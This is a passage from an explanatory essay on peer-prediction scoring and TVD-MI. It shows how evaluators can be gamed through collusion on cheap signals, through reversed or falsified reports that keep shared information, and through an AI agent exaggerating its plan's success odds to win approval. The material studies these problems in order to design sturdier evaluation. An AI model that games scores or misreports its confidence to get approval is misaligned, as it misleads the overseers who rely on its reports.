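The deduction for chance grows with the reward. Under the fixed payment, larger rewards reduce the share that needs checking towards zero, because the effort matters less. With peer comparison, the share never falls below 40 per cent, because larger rewards also make the odd-number rule pay better.

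Gao and colleagues prove that, for every scheme of this type that they knew of, the peer comparison never reduces the number of checks needed. For some schemes, the proof requires a further condition on the scoring rule. One of the schemes rewards two students for matching on the same essay and subtracts their chance of matching on different ones. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, this is essentially payment by TVD-MI, so the result is directly relevant to that score. Wright and others had earlier used the simpler scheme, with checks by teaching assistants, over three years of a large class, and Gao and colleagues report that it worked well.

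The comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard, since careful grading must be the outcome that students like best. Even without checks, careful grading is stable in this example. If everyone else grades carefully, a student earns 0.24 by doing the same and nothing by following essay numbers. Students who can't talk to each other might well keep grading carefully. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed, since several studies found that people reported truthfully and another found that they colluded. They also assume that rewards cost the teacher nothing, which is reasonable for marks or points but not for money.

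The simpler scheme also needs a trusted evaluator. The information-based scores are meant partly for work that nobody can check reliably, and checking 20 per cent of such work may be as impossible as checking 52 per cent. In an intermediate scheme by de Alfaro and others, the assistant checks only a small group of students at the top of a tree, and the teacher compares each lower layer with the layer above it. Careful grading is then the only stable outcome if the checks on the top layer are strong enough and every student knows which layer they are in.

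### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying different rates for different kinds of information. The teacher pays for information about the writing only to the extent that it goes beyond length, and for information about quality only to the extent that it goes beyond both length and writing. To do this, she compares quality grades among essays with the same length and the same standard of writing. If two graders pass every essay without typos, they give the same grade to every essay in such a group, and their agreement earns nothing.

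In the example with ten evaluators, a full report contains 0.0115 nats about the peer's quality judgement beyond what length and writing reveal, while a report on only length and writing contains 0.0041. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that the lowest workable payment rates are about 424 units per nat for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. At these rates, a full report earns 5 units, which just covers a quick evaluator's effort, and a report on only length and writing earns 1.86, which is less than the 2 units of effort it takes. The slow evaluators drop out, and the teacher gets two careful reports for about 10 units, compared with about 2,400 at a single rate.

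To set those rates, the teacher has to know how much effort each judgement takes and how informative it is. She also has to know which signals take little effort to obtain, or give each evaluator enough similar essays so that she can learn this from their reports. At least two evaluators must find the full effort worthwhile, since each needs a careful peer for comparison.

The scheme also relies on careful evaluators knowing what hasty ones would say, because they have to report those hasty judgements as well as their own. This is often a reasonable assumption. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who has looked it up probably also knows that most people will say Florida, and may say Florida too if the pay depends on agreement. An expert who is asked separately for the answer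 and for what less informed people would say can report both.

The same question shows a limit of an idea behind some newer schemes for AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a 2026 paper on training models by peer prediction, rewards a model when its answer helps another model predict a third model's answer, on the reasoning that honest and informative answers are better predictors of others' answers. That is plausible if the other models mostly answer correctly, but on a question like this one the popular mistake may predict their answers better than the truth does.

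The remedy can also greatly overpay evaluators who use a signal the teacher missed. Suppose the essays are numbered, and the teacher hasn't thought of the numbers as a signal that takes little effort to observe. If the evaluators report "good" for only the odd-numbered essays, their quality judgements share 0.693 nats of information that length and writing don't explain. At 424 units per nat, each evaluator earns about 294 units without reading anything, nearly 60 times the pay for a careful report.

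For text, GEM-S applies a simple version of this remedy to the paper's abstract. A reviewer could still earn credit for other things every reviewer can see at a glance, such as the number of figures or the authors' names.

### When an informative report is false or unhelpful

Suppose an agent always knows whether a plan passed, and a peer is right 90 per cent of the time. If the agent reports honestly, the two agree in 90 per cent of cases and their TVD-MI is 0.40. If it reverses every report, all its reports are false and agreement falls to 10 per cent, but the TVD-MI is still 0.40, because the measure depends only on how far agreement is from chance, in either direction.

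More realistic distortions can also preserve information. If an agent moves every decimal point in a dosage chart one place to the right, anyone who knows about the change can recover the original numbers, but a nurse who doesn't know would give ten times the correct dose. Mutual information measures what a reader could recover by knowing how the agent writes its reports, while quality usually depends on what readers believe when they take a report literally.

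A critic that rewards only agreement would penalise the reversal, as in Robertson's coin-flip example. But if the peer also reverses its reports, the two again agree 90 per cent of the time and both get the full score.

Text with false statements also avoids a low score when it contains enough true ones. Some of Robertson and Koyejo's simulated agents added hints of a conspiracy to their news summaries, and others changed details such as numbers and places. The table gives the average scores for these summaries, for faithful ones and for the human-written ones that came with the articles. Each judge's score reflects how often that judge preferred the summary to others.

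| News summary | TVD-MI | Judge with the article | Judge without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by the model | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Human reference | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| With added conspiracies | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| With altered facts | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |

Human summaries score only 0.013 higher on TVD-MI than those with added hints of conspiracy, probably because the hints leave in place the names, places and events that link a summary to others of the same article. Altering the facts removes some of those links, and TVD-MI falls much further.

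The judges did worse when comparing the invented conspiracies with the human summaries, and both strongly preferred the conspiracies. In the first version of their paper, Robertson and Koyejo concluded that organisations using LLM judges were "rewarding deception". The table gives weaker support for that conclusion, because both judges preferred the faithful summaries to the ones with conspiracies, so they didn't favour invention as such. They seem to have disliked the human summaries, and may have wanted more detail. The human summaries averaged 43 words, while the model's faithful ones averaged 106.

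Length may also explain part of the human summaries' TVD-MI scores. A good short summary leaves out details that most longer ones include, so it has fewer chances to match them. The other summaries in the comparison also all came from one model, which gave the faithful ones the advantage of resembling each other. Even if readers want 43 words, a writer paid by TVD-MI score has an incentive to add the details.

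The peer reviews in the same study are a clearer failure for TVD-MI.

| Peer review | TVD-MI | Judge with the paper | Judge without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by the model | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| With altered results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Human reference | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| With misdescribed methods | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |

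Reviews that misreport a paper's results scored within 0.01 of faithful ones, as did reviews based on two or three sentences of notes per section. Both scored well above human-written reviews. A few correct sentences about the topic are probably enough to identify the paper, after which accurate numbers would add little to the critic's score. The judge with access to the paper separated the faithful reviews from the altered ones much better, although it also ranked the human reviews last.

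Measuring shared information can also miss the most valuable part of a report. If only one reviewer finds an error in a proof, nothing in the other reviews matches it, so the reviewer earns nothing extra for finding it. Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme would pay for it only if at least one other reviewer was careful enough to find it too. In the current version of their paper, Robertson and Koyejo accept that TVD-MI measures what a report shares with other reports, not whether it is correct, and they recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

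### Agents who gain from misleading

An agent who cares only about the score gains nothing by reversing its reports, because they earn the same pay as honest ones. But a reviewer may also want a rival's paper rejected. Suppose a journal pays 100 dollars per unit of TVD-MI, an honest review scores 0.40 and a hostile, misleading one scores 0.35. These scores satisfy the inequality, but the misleading review costs the reviewer only 5 dollars. The reviewer will accept that loss if the rejection is worth more to them. If the reviewer can mislead readers without losing any shared information, the pay is the same, so any benefit from the rejection is reason enough to mislead.

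Lovén and Tarkoma's *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a related problem in which the evaluator eventually learns the outcome. An agent, such as an AI system asking for permission to act, reports how likely its plan is to succeed. The evaluator pays it by a proper score, a payment rule under which an agent with no other interest does best by reporting what it believes. But the evaluator also uses the report to decide whether to approve the plan, and the agent wants approval.

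Suppose the evaluator gains 2 from a success and loses 3 from a failure, so it should approve plans with at least a 60 per cent chance of success. Under the Brier score, a common proper score, an agent that exaggerates a probability by d worsens its score by d² on average. If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale, the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get it, because 0.2² is 0.04. An evaluator that approves every report of 60 per cent or more will therefore approve some plans that the agents believe have only a 40 per cent chance.

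The evaluator can fix this by raising the bar to 80 per cent. Claiming 80 is then just worthwhile for an agent who believes 60 per cent, but not for one who believes 55, who would lose 0.0625 by exaggerating by 0.25. Exactly the right plans get approval, although every agent whose belief lies between 60 and 80 per cent reports 80. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, whatever the distribution of beliefs, as long as approval isn't worth more than the cost of claiming certainty, which in this example is 0.16 for an agent who believes 60 per cent.

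They also prove that the evaluator can't get the same result while keeping the reports honest. To sort the plans perfectly, the evaluator has to make the chance of approval rise sharply somewhere, which gives agents just below that point a reason to exaggerate. A gradual rule also works if it is steep enough. In this example, the chance of approval could rise from zero at 70 per cent to certainty at 80, but no more slowly.

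So the evaluator can still make a good decision even when an outside stake makes the agent's report inaccurate. But if it also wanted the probabilities for another purpose, such as buying insurance, it can't tell from a report of 80 per cent whether the chance is 60 or 80 per cent. To set the bar for approval, the evaluator also needs to know how much the agent values approval compared with its score.

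These theorems don't carry over to information-based scores. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, scoring against the outcome penalizes every exaggeration, and the evaluator can calculate how far an agent will exaggerate. When an agent's report is compared only with a peer's, a lie reduces the agent's score only by the shared information it destroys, which may be zero. The evaluator then can't set a threshold that honest agents can meet but that is not worthwhile for dishonest agents to meet.

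### A task that meets the conditions

An information-based score is harder to game if the evaluator fixes what a report must contain, so that an agent can't add a byline or drop the decision. Agents should see the source but not each other's reports, and they should have nothing easy to coordinate on. The test for a match should take statements at face value, as readers will. It also helps if the peers are mostly competent and nobody gains from a wrong report.

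Copying old weather records comes close. Suppose an archive has scanned a century of handwritten temperatures and pays clerks to type in the last digit of each one. It crops out each digit and shows it alone, without a page number or date, to two clerks who don't know each other. The digits appear in random order, the form accepts only one digit, and neither clerk has a stake in what the temperatures were. The score is the rate at which the two clerks match, minus the 10 per cent expected by chance.

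If all ten digits are equally common and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, the expected score is

(10/9) × (a − 0.1) × (b − 0.1),

where a and b are the shares of digits that the two clerks get right. With a peer who is right 98 per cent of the time, a clerk who is equally careful scores 0.86. A clerk who guesses every fifth digit gets 80 per cent right and scores 0.69. One who encodes every digit by subtracting it from 9 has kept all the information, but scores about −0.10 because the entries no longer match.

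For a given peer, the score rises linearly with the clerk's accuracy, by about 0.01 per percentage point, so it meets even the strict condition for a score that no change in behaviour can hack. The score rises more slowly if the peer is less careful, at roughly half that rate if the peer is right 55 per cent of the time. The clerk still gains from reading the digits unless the peer guesses every one.
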